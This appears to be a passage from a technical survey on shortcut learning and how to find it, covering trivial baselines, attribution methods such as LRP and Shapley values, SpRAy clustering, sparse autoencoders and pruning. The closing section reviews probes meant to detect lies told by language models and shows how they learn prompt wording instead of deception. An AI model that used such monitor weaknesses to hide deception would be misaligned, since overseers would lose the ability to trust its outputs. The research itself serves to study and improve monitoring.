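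Unlike a blind membership classifier, a hypothesis-only model might beat chance without using a shortcut. Poliak and colleagues point out that it might use knowledge about the world. For example, one dataset includes the hypothesis that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, which a reader can judge without any premise. But such knowledge helps little in deciding what is happening in an unseen photograph, so the SNLI result is still good evidence of a shortcut.

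### Look-up tables and last steps

Companies log the sequence of activities involved in handling each loan application or support request. In next-activity prediction, a model gets the beginning of such a sequence, called a prefix, and predicts the next activity. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) measured how many test prefixes also appeared in the training set, with the same activities in the same order. This overlap, which the paper calls example leakage, was above 80% in all five logs it examined and close to 100% in two.

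They then built a baseline that mostly looks up the answer. If it finds the prefix in the training set, it predicts the activity that most often came next there. If not, it predicts from the last activity alone. It matched a neural network's accuracy on the two logs with almost complete overlap and was a few percentage points less accurate on the others. Neither method could reach 100% accuracy, because cases that begin identically can continue differently.

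The trivial baseline also exposes these duplicates, although they are leakage and not a shortcut. The high scores may still be useful, because business processes repeat and a look-up table might serve a company quite well. But the benchmark cannot show whether the network would handle a new sequence any better than the table. The overlap also depends on the prediction task. *Working My Way Back to You* (2025) reports much less of it when a model predicts the next activity of an employee or other resource instead of the next activity in a case.

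Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, tried an even simpler baseline on seven logs. It predicts whichever activity most often followed the most recent one in training. Fine-tuned language models with up to four billion parameters outperformed it on only two of the logs. The baseline took a second or two to run, while the largest family of models took between 4 and 281 minutes. None of the earlier next-activity papers that Weytjens and Weber cite included such a baseline. Small networks trained from scratch often beat the baseline, though, so the logs do contain predictive patterns that it misses.

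The last activity is legitimate information about the next one, so here a strong baseline mainly shows that the task is easy. Position in a sequence can be a more suspicious predictor. In some benchmarks, the task is to identify the step that caused an AI agent to fail. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), only 11.1% of the failures in one benchmark had a decisive step that replaying the run could confirm. Where such steps are rare, the labeled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, and a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than guessing.

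### What the score leaves open

A strong baseline proves that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tested three models that also read the premise on the SNLI test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best model scored 72.7% on these, compared with 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right. They concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But the classifier got all of the harder examples wrong, so the best model must have used something else to get most of them right.

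Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took examples that a partial-input baseline labeled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input often followed the new context, even though the cue in the other sentence still pointed to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) qualifies this result by showing that how much a model depends on one part of the input varies with the task and the data. Testing whether a model uses a shortcut therefore requires test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the correct label. The matched benchmarks provided such data for membership inference, and most of the attacks' apparent success disappeared.

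A weak baseline does not rule out a shortcut, because the baseline may be unable to detect it. On the LAION-MI benchmark, Emelyanov and colleagues gave a blind classifier simple image features. It found 1.11% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members, which is about as good as guessing, and they judged the benchmark mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues had earlier used the captions instead and found 8.9% of the members. The non-members' captions were machine translations into English, so they lacked the occasional Russian letters and unusual spaces that appeared in the members' captions.

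Baselines that use only part of the input cannot detect some shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an artificial dataset with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each of the three labels corresponds to three of the nine pairs of code words, and no single word favors any label. A model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than guess, but a model given both can determine every label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

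A bag-of-words test ignores word order, so it could also miss a shortcut that depends on it. Shi and colleagues removed non-members if 20% or more of their 13-word sequences also appeared in the training data, so the remaining non-members may contain fewer stock phrases than the members. Any language model might then predict the members more easily, even if it had never trained on them.

A stronger control is to run the same attack on a second model that trained on none of the texts. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables. Any accuracy the attack achieves on the second model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the accuracy above that level is evidence of membership. The control can pick up differences that a word count would miss, but it requires a suitable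 second model as well as the data.

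## Finding the shortcut with explanations

An explanation method, unlike a trivial baseline, starts from the trained model. It points to a possible shortcut that a person can name and then test, such as a tag in the corner of a photograph.

### Coefficients of a linear model

A linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Sorting the inputs by weight gives a single ranking that holds for every example. This works well when the shortcut is one column in a table or one word in a text. For instance, Meeus and colleagues could see that their blind word classifier used old spellings to recognize books in a training set.

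The size of a weight depends on the units. A weight of 0.9 per degree Celsius is the same as 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit, so it makes sense to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its column before ranking. The model can also split the weight between two columns that carry the same information, which makes each look less important. The ranking cannot reveal a shortcut that consists of a combination of inputs unless someone has added a column for that combination.

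Nonlinear models need a different kind of explanation, because an input can matter in one example and not in another. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that may recognize one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails. Averaging over all the ships shows only that the center of the image matters, which is of little use to a developer.

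### Attributions for single predictions

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in part $p$ of the input would change the output:

$$s_p = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. It starts with the output score and works backward through the network, sharing out each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed into it:

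$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, usually its activation times the connecting weight. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, its two inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

LRP scores can be negative, which means that part of the input counts against a class. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to recognize smiles in watermarked photographs, and they usually made the watermark bolder on smiling faces. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth had a positive score for "not smiling" and the watermark had a negative one.

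Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. The players here are the $n$ features, and $\nu(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. A feature's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it joins the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big(\nu(S\cup\{i\}) - \nu(S)\big)$$

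Suppose a sepsis model uses two features, a dominant one (an antibiotic order) and a weak one (a slow rise in temperature). It predicts a risk of 10% with neither feature, 70% with only the order, 20% with only the rise, and 74% with both. The order adds 60 points when added first and 54 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 57. The rise adds 10 points when added first and 4 when added second, so its value is 7. The two values sum to 64, the difference in points between 10% and 74%.

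Twenty features give more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. Someone also has to decide what "absent" means. A common choice is to replace the feature with a reference value, such as its average.

The three methods measure different things, as a linear model with no intercept shows. Suppose the model's weight on the antibiotic order is 2, and 30% of patients have an order, so the reference value is 0.3.

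| Patient | Gradient | LRP | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an order | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Has no order | 2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The gradient is the same for both patients because adding or removing an order would change the score equally. LRP assigns zero relevance to an absent order. The Shapley value for the second patient is negative because the missing order lowers the score compared with the average patient. If the absence of a marker is the shortcut, this basic form of LRP will not show it.

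Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradients with LRP on networks that played the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. As the networks learned during training to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, LRP assigned the tunnel a growing share of the relevance. The gradient maps never highlighted the tunnel, and they marked the area around the ball more than the ball itself. These maps evidently showed where moving the ball would change the output most.

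### The copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarizes small patterns in each region of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. On horses, the two had nearly equal average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images of the object above the rest), with 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

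The heat maps placed most of the network's relevance on the horse and rider, but for some images they placed most of the Fisher vector model's relevance on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers went through the data and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse images. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organizers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years.

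The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. In another image, they placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly found no horse in that picture, but found one after they added the tag.

Inserting the tag is a more convincing test than removing it. Removal can disturb a model for other reasons, such as traces of the editing, but those would hardly make a model mistake a car for a horse. The published edits cover only a few images, but the test set offers broader support. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in images with a tag than in images without one, while the network's share barely differed.

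Comparing groups of images without editing them can mislead. Both classifiers did better on images of horses jumping over hurdles, but the heat maps linked the hurdles to the predictions only for the Fisher vector model. For the network, they placed the relevance on the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and on the riders' knees.

Heat maps can also help detect background shortcuts when someone has drawn boxes around the objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the box by the average inside it. The ratio was especially high for the Fisher vector model on boats, which it recognized by the water. Boats below the horizon counted against the label "boat", because they covered some of the water.

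### People who walk alone

Attributions can also show that a model hardly uses information its developers thought was important. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) examined models that predict where a person or vehicle will go next from that person's or vehicle's past path and the paths of others nearby. Developers had partly credited the models' accuracy to how they handled interactions.

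The researchers calculated Shapley values for the models' performance instead of their predictions, so a feature scored well if it made the forecast more accurate. To drop a neighbor, they cut its connection to the target inside the model, as if the neighbor had never been there. To drop the target's own past, they replaced it with standing still. Because the neighbors change from scene to scene, they took the highest neighbor value in each scene and averaged these:

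$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi(x_j)\big]$$

As a control, they added a random agent from another time or scene, which should contribute nothing.

On three standard benchmarks of pedestrians and traffic, the target's own past contributed by far the most. The social score was close to zero, and real neighbors contributed about as little as the random agent. The researchers then trained models on SportVU, which contains tracking data from professional basketball games. In these models, the other players and the ball contributed substantially, much more than a random agent.

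Taking the highest of several values inflates the social score somewhat, but not the random agent's score. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by removing all the neighbors at once. The table shows the errors of Trajectron++, one of the models, measured as the distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths. Units differ between datasets.

| Dataset | Average error, with neighbors | Without | Error at the end point, with neighbors | Without |
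|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Stanford Drone (campus traffic) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| nuScenes (road traffic) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 5.31 | 8.98 |

The same design used the neighbors in basketball, so the most likely explanation is that neighbors added little to predictions in the other datasets, where people mostly keep moving in the same direction. A person's past path is legitimate information and is enough for most forecasts, but relying on it alone becomes a shortcut when the model has to work in crowds or traffic where people react to each other.

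Makansi and colleagues caution that neighbors may influence where people go even when the neighbors' Shapley value is near zero, because the model may have failed to learn that influence.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different answer. The method searches for the smallest such change, given some measure of distance $d$:

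$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Making the smallest change to an input that flips the model's prediction gives a second example to compare with the first. If the smallest change that turns "sepsis" into "no sepsis" deletes an antibiotic order and leaves every vital sign as it was, the order is a likely shortcut.

Counterfactuals are particularly useful for shortcuts that have no location, such as the overall color of an image or the tone of a text. They can also show which property of a marker matters. In the smile photographs, every picture had a watermark and only its boldness varied with the label. A heat map shows only that the corner matters, while a good counterfactual should show the watermark fading. The search for a counterfactual has to stay within realistic images, because invisible noise can flip many classifiers' predictions without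 explaining them.

In text, a language model can write the changed version. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used this to check suspected shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained on natural language inference. They started from patterns in the wording, such as negation. For each pattern, GPT-4o rewrote examples so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. A short program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the label still held. The researchers then measured how far the edit moved the probability of the label $y_k$ that usually goes with the pattern:

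$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x)$$

BERT's probability fell by enough to count as reliance for 9 of the 10 patterns, and RoBERTa's did for 6. The patterns that go with contradiction did not affect RoBERTa, although it had trained on the same data as BERT. In a separate test on sentiment classification, none of the patterns met the threshold for reliance.

When several patterns occurred in the same example, the edit removed them together, so some of the effect credited to one pattern may be due to another.

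### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A single heat map can reveal a shortcut only if someone happens to look at the right image, and four out of five horse pictures had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a whole class into groups.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
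3. Build a similarity graph. Each map is a point, and two maps get a connection ($w_{ij} = 1$) if either is among the other's nearest neighbors.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - W$. $W$ is the table of connections, and $D$ has each map's number of connections on its diagonal.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests how many clusters there are. An ordinary clustering method can then use the matching eigenvectors to assign each map to a cluster.
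6. Inspect the images and maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

An example with four maps shows why the eigenvalues reveal clusters. Suppose maps 1 and 2 are connected, maps 3 and 4 are connected, and nothing links the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Adding a weak connection of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The groups are no longer fully separate, but the jump after the second eigenvalue is still obvious.

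Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes. For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, SpRAy found four clusters:

- horses with riders
- a copyright tag on upright pictures
- a copyright tag on wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

The same analysis found only one cluster in the raw photographs and only one in the network's maps. The tag was too small to separate the photographs, but it dominated the relevance in the Fisher vector model.

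In the deep network, SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when inspecting heat maps by hand. One cluster of airplane heat maps had its relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels. For airplanes this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

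*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to ImageNet and identified classes in which models relied on artifacts. Delzer and Bender point out that the maps can also come from a deeper layer of the network. This helps when two features cover the same pixels, such as a background texture and a color cast, because separate units in that layer may represent them. They also found that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or when very few examples lack the shortcut.

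### Language-model descriptions and sparse autoencoders

Someone still has to say what the members of a cluster have in common, and recent methods use language models for part of that work. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* does this for sound. The method silences random parts of a recording, finds which tenth-of-a-second pieces affect the classifier most, and keeps roughly the top 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and proposes five recurring concepts, which count only if at least three of the six audio models support them.

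The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. It gave "laughter" for the applause classifier, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. None of these descriptions appeared for classifiers trained on clips without the planted sound. It described the fourth shortcut, wind in bird recordings, only as "continuous sound". It also produced false leads, such as "explosion" for dense applause, so a person still needs to listen to the clips.

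Researchers can also look inside a model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of numbers called latents. Only a few latents are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognize. Researchers label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by asking a language model to describe those inputs.

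Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found latents for land and water backgrounds, blond hair and written text in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Researchers already knew about these shortcuts, so the result shows that latents can represent a shortcut but not that they can reveal a new one. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined an object detector without starting from a list of known shortcuts, and flagged as spurious a latent that responded to hands. It identified the latent by inspecting examples, which shows what activates the latent but not how much the detector's output depends on it.

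Latents can also help people search a dataset before training a model on it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through a language model and recorded which of about 61,500 labeled latents were active in each. They then looked for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. Such a pair, for example "Croatian" and "emojis", may be an artifact.

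To test this, the researchers hid ten texts with artificial correlations among 990 ordinary ones. Using the latents, they recovered the correlations, whereas a language model that read the texts directly found them only when the texts were shuffled into certain orders. They also found a real case in the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Math prompts with a particular format were correlated with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the trained model had learned to produce it.

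When the suspected shortcut is already fairly specific, pairs of examples can narrow the search. *SteerRM* (2026) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It generates pairs of answers that differ only in format or style and uses them to identify the latents that respond to format.

The choice of suspect concepts can also be automated. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated procedure that picks out spurious concepts among the latents of a chest X-ray model. This requires medical knowledge, for example that a chest drain treats a collapsed lung and is not a sign of one. When the researchers trained the model not to rely on the chosen concepts, its worst-group accuracy rose to about the highest level possible, which suggests that the choices were good.

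Such judgments can be wrong about what causes a failure. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 model to rank the latents used by small classifiers, so that the researchers could drop those that seemed spurious. If spurious latents were the main reason the classifiers failed, dropping them should have improved performance on new kinds of data. The results indicated that they were not the main reason.

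### From a ranked list to a short list

All these methods can produce more candidates than anyone has time to test. The following procedure adapts the filters that Ravuru and Srivastava used for text.

1. Rank the features by the average size of their attributions, separately for each class. Also list those with a very high attribution in a small share of examples. A tag that scores 0.5 in a fifth of the horse images averages 0.1, so it would rank below a feature that scores 0.15 in all of them.

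2. Merge features that mark nearly the same examples. An antibiotic order and the pharmacy's record of filling it may each get half the credit, and deleting only one would change little.

3. Ask someone who knows the field two questions about each feature: would it be available when the prediction is needed, and should it still predict the label in use? Keep the features that fail either question, and those for which nobody is sure.

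4. Check that each remaining feature really goes with the label, using one part of the data to find the association and another to confirm it. Among 1,000 features with no real association, about 50 will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

5. Look at examples that have the feature but not its usual label. Suppose a model wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 30% of the sentence pairs that contain "never" and are not contradictions, but for only 10% of similar pairs without the word. "Never" stays on the list.

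6. Edit the feature out of some examples and into others, as with the copyright tag, and make an irrelevant edit of the same size for comparison. The short list consists of the features whose edits move the predictions in the expected direction by clearly more than the irrelevant edit does.

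## When explanations miss the shortcut

The copyright tag in the horse photographs was an easy shortcut to find with heat maps because it was small, visible and plainly unrelated to horses, and the researchers had images that contained it. Explanations are much less dependable when any of these conditions is missing.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Most demonstrations of explanation methods use a shortcut that the researchers already know about. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the methods help someone who is unaware of the shortcut. Its example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

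They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

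They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The table shows the results for gradient maps and the tag. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Bone age (hands) | Knees | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images vs. ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model on tagged images vs. ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
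| Spurious vs. normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

When the tag was in the picture, the heat maps of models that relied on it highlighted it fairly well. But the maps of models that did not use the tag highlighted it almost as well, and slightly better on dogs. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the heat-map methods did poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

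Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that maps of untagged images do not reveal the shortcut. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because weak similarity means the two models' maps differed. But the engineer has no normal model to compare with, and an untagged image has no tag for the map to mark.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. It had trouble detecting the blur, and its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the shortcut. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. It helped only if the user already knew to choose an input containing the signal.

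Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 in both groups. Only the warned participants who used TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. The median among everyone else who saw an explanation was 3.

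The explanations did poorly, but they had some effect. Unwarned participants who used heat maps or TCAV gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious models a 3, so these explanations made them more hesitant about the spurious models. Those who used training-point ranking gave both kinds of model a median of 3.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on 140 of these models to tell from a single explanation which group a model belonged to, and tested it on the other 60. With heat maps, it was right 83.1% of the time for a stripe and 79.9% for a small square, where guessing would give 50%. It was right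 90.1% of the time even when the images had no stripe, if they came from the class that had carried the stripe in training.

They also found that when they replaced the heat maps with random noise, the noise still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. The scores in the table above are therefore hard to interpret on their own.

The classifier is of limited use to the engineer, though, because it learned from many models that the researchers had labeled as relying on that particular signal. An engineer with a single model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

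People can also become less watchful when they receive more information. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, which sounds high but is lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes.

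All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it showed which features the model used, and no participant fully identified them. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and reported more trust in it than the group with the least information.

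Correll and colleagues left out feature importances on purpose, so their experiment does not test attributions. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that showing the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's understanding of biased models by 0.68 standard deviations. It also made them somewhat more aware of the bias and somewhat less trusting.

Even an explanation that reveals a shortcut may not change what people do. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which biased diagnostic models made clinicians less accurate. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians regain that accuracy.

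### Shortcuts without a location

A heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but some shortcuts have no specific location. Delzer and Bender mention networks that "detected" cancer from staining patterns typical of one scanner or laboratory. Such a color cast can cover the whole image.

A simple classifier shows what goes wrong. Suppose it uses only the average redness of an image with $n$ pixels, where $r_p$ is how much redder pixel $p$ is than a neutral gray:

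$$f(x) = \frac{w}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} r_p$$

The gradient is $w/n$ at every pixel, so a gradient map is uniform. LRP gives pixel $p$ a relevance of $w r_p/n$, so its map reproduces the redness of the image. On a stained tissue slide, that map would highlight the reddest tissue, and a pathologist could easily conclude that the model was using the tissue's structure, even though its output would be the same if all the pixels were shuffled.

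*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows the same problem in a trained model. The model was meant to flag unusual pictures of digits, but it had learned to treat any red digit, and any 1, as normal. For 7s and 9s in other colors, the heat maps highlighted the bar of the 7 and the loop of the 9, which distinguish them from a 1, but did not indicate that color mattered. Counterfactual images revealed the role of color, because turning the digit red was enough to make the model treat it as normal.

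Counterfactuals are probably the best answer to this problem, provided that the image generator can vary the property. *Explaining in Style* (2021) had already recommended them for properties such as size and color. A generator trained only on slides from one scanner may be unable to produce another scanner's tint. Lists of influential training examples can help too, since a shared tint is visible in a row of pictures. When Cardozo and colleagues added noise to entire images, their classifier identified the affected models 79.5% of the time from such lists and 71.7% of the time from heat maps. If someone already suspects the color, it's simpler to change the tint of some test images and see whether the predictions change.

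### When the user and the explanation agree

An image model may depend on copyright tags even if every heat map a user checks highlights the horse, because the pictures checked may not contain tags. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a unit that responds only to tags gets no relevance in pictures without them. The explanations are accurate for those pictures, but they don't show what the model would do with a tagged picture of a cat.

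*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) studies the case where a user receives a model from someone else, has no access to most of its training data, and checks it on a small set of images that happen not to contain the shortcut. Clustering the heat maps cannot reveal the shortcut, because none of them shows it.

Their remedy is to weaken every part of the network that the approved explanations did not involve. They call it exposure minimization. For a unit with activation $a$, the method multiplies the outgoing weights by a factor $c$. It chooses $c$ to keep the explanations close to the approved ones while making the network less sensitive overall. In the simplest version, $c$ minimizes

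$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(c-1)^2 + \lambda c^2$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the approved images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. The first term is the change in the explanations, and the second is the sensitivity that remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unit that responds to horses and has an average squared activation of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, while one that responds to tags and has an average squared activation of 0.01 keeps about 1%.

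A single unit often responds to several features, so cutting it can damage a valid one along with the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues therefore also applied the rule to the principal components of the activations, the directions in which they vary most over the approved images. They tested both versions by adding the shortcut to every test image, whatever its class.

In one test, 70% of the training images of the digit 8 had a three-pixel mark in the corner. The original model lost about 30% of its accuracy when all the test digits had the mark. The pruned models lost almost none, and their accuracy on clean digits stayed within 4% of the original's.

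The skin lesion task was harder. Some training images of moles contained colored patches, and no method completely removed the model's reliance on them. Pruning the principal components raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points without reducing accuracy on images without them.

Ordinary retraining on clean lesion images left accuracy on the patched images almost unchanged. This is expected, because a unit that is never active during retraining contributes nothing to the output, so the loss produces no gradient on its outgoing weights. Retraining on clean data alone may therefore leave an old shortcut intact.

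Pruning also weakens useful features that the approved images do not involve. In a task where images of mountain bikes had a gray frame, the shortcut had only a small effect, and none of the methods improved accuracy on framed images. The user also has to choose $\lambda$ without measuring the benefit, since that would require examples of the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean images by between 1% and 5%. Pruning is a reasonable precaution with a model of unknown origin, but it does not identify the shortcut, and it cannot remove one that appears in the approved images and that the user mistakes for a sound feature.

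### When a probe learns its own shortcut

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut even if the model it examines has none. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem arising in a study of how models that process both images and text represent diagrams. The diagrams had five lettered nodes connected by arrows. A probe received the model's activations for one small patch of the image and had to predict, for example, the color of node A.

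In pilot experiments, probes were almost perfect on certain patches because they reported whatever color was in the patch, without identifying node A. The researchers solved this by adding an equal number of diagrams in which the node or arrow in question was missing and the correct answer was "absent". A red patch now went with "red" in some diagrams and "absent" in others, so the probe also needed evidence that node A was there.

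The same thing can happen with probes meant to detect lies, and it matters more there because developers hope to use these probes to monitor language models. One common method gives the model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. Only the instruction differs, so the probe can tell them apart by any trace of the instruction, including its wording.

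Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes with different settings in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. With the standard instructions, a probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies that a model told under pressure. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues think different instructions capture different kinds of deceptive intent. They may be right, but performance would also depend heavily on the instructions if the probes had partly learned their wording.

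von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated lying from some of the things that usually accompany it. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. They count the characters' false answers as lies because the models contradict what they say as assistants.

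On Llama 3.3 70B, six existing probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a prompt that assigned a character, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer predicted the label.

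In this version, the true answer is also less likely than the false one given the prompt, and it goes against the model's assigned role. To separate these influences, the researchers built more control datasets. In one, the model must put its answer to a sum in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer is written as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. The table shows the AUROCs by how each probe was trained.

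| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (principal component) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
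| Honest or dishonest instructions (classifier) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers had the same prompt, two of the six existing probes did worse than guessing and two others lost about 0.1 AUROC. The remaining two hardly changed, but they did very badly on the brackets test. One had an AUROC of 0.032 there, meaning it rated the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons. It was evidently responding to whether the model had followed instructions.

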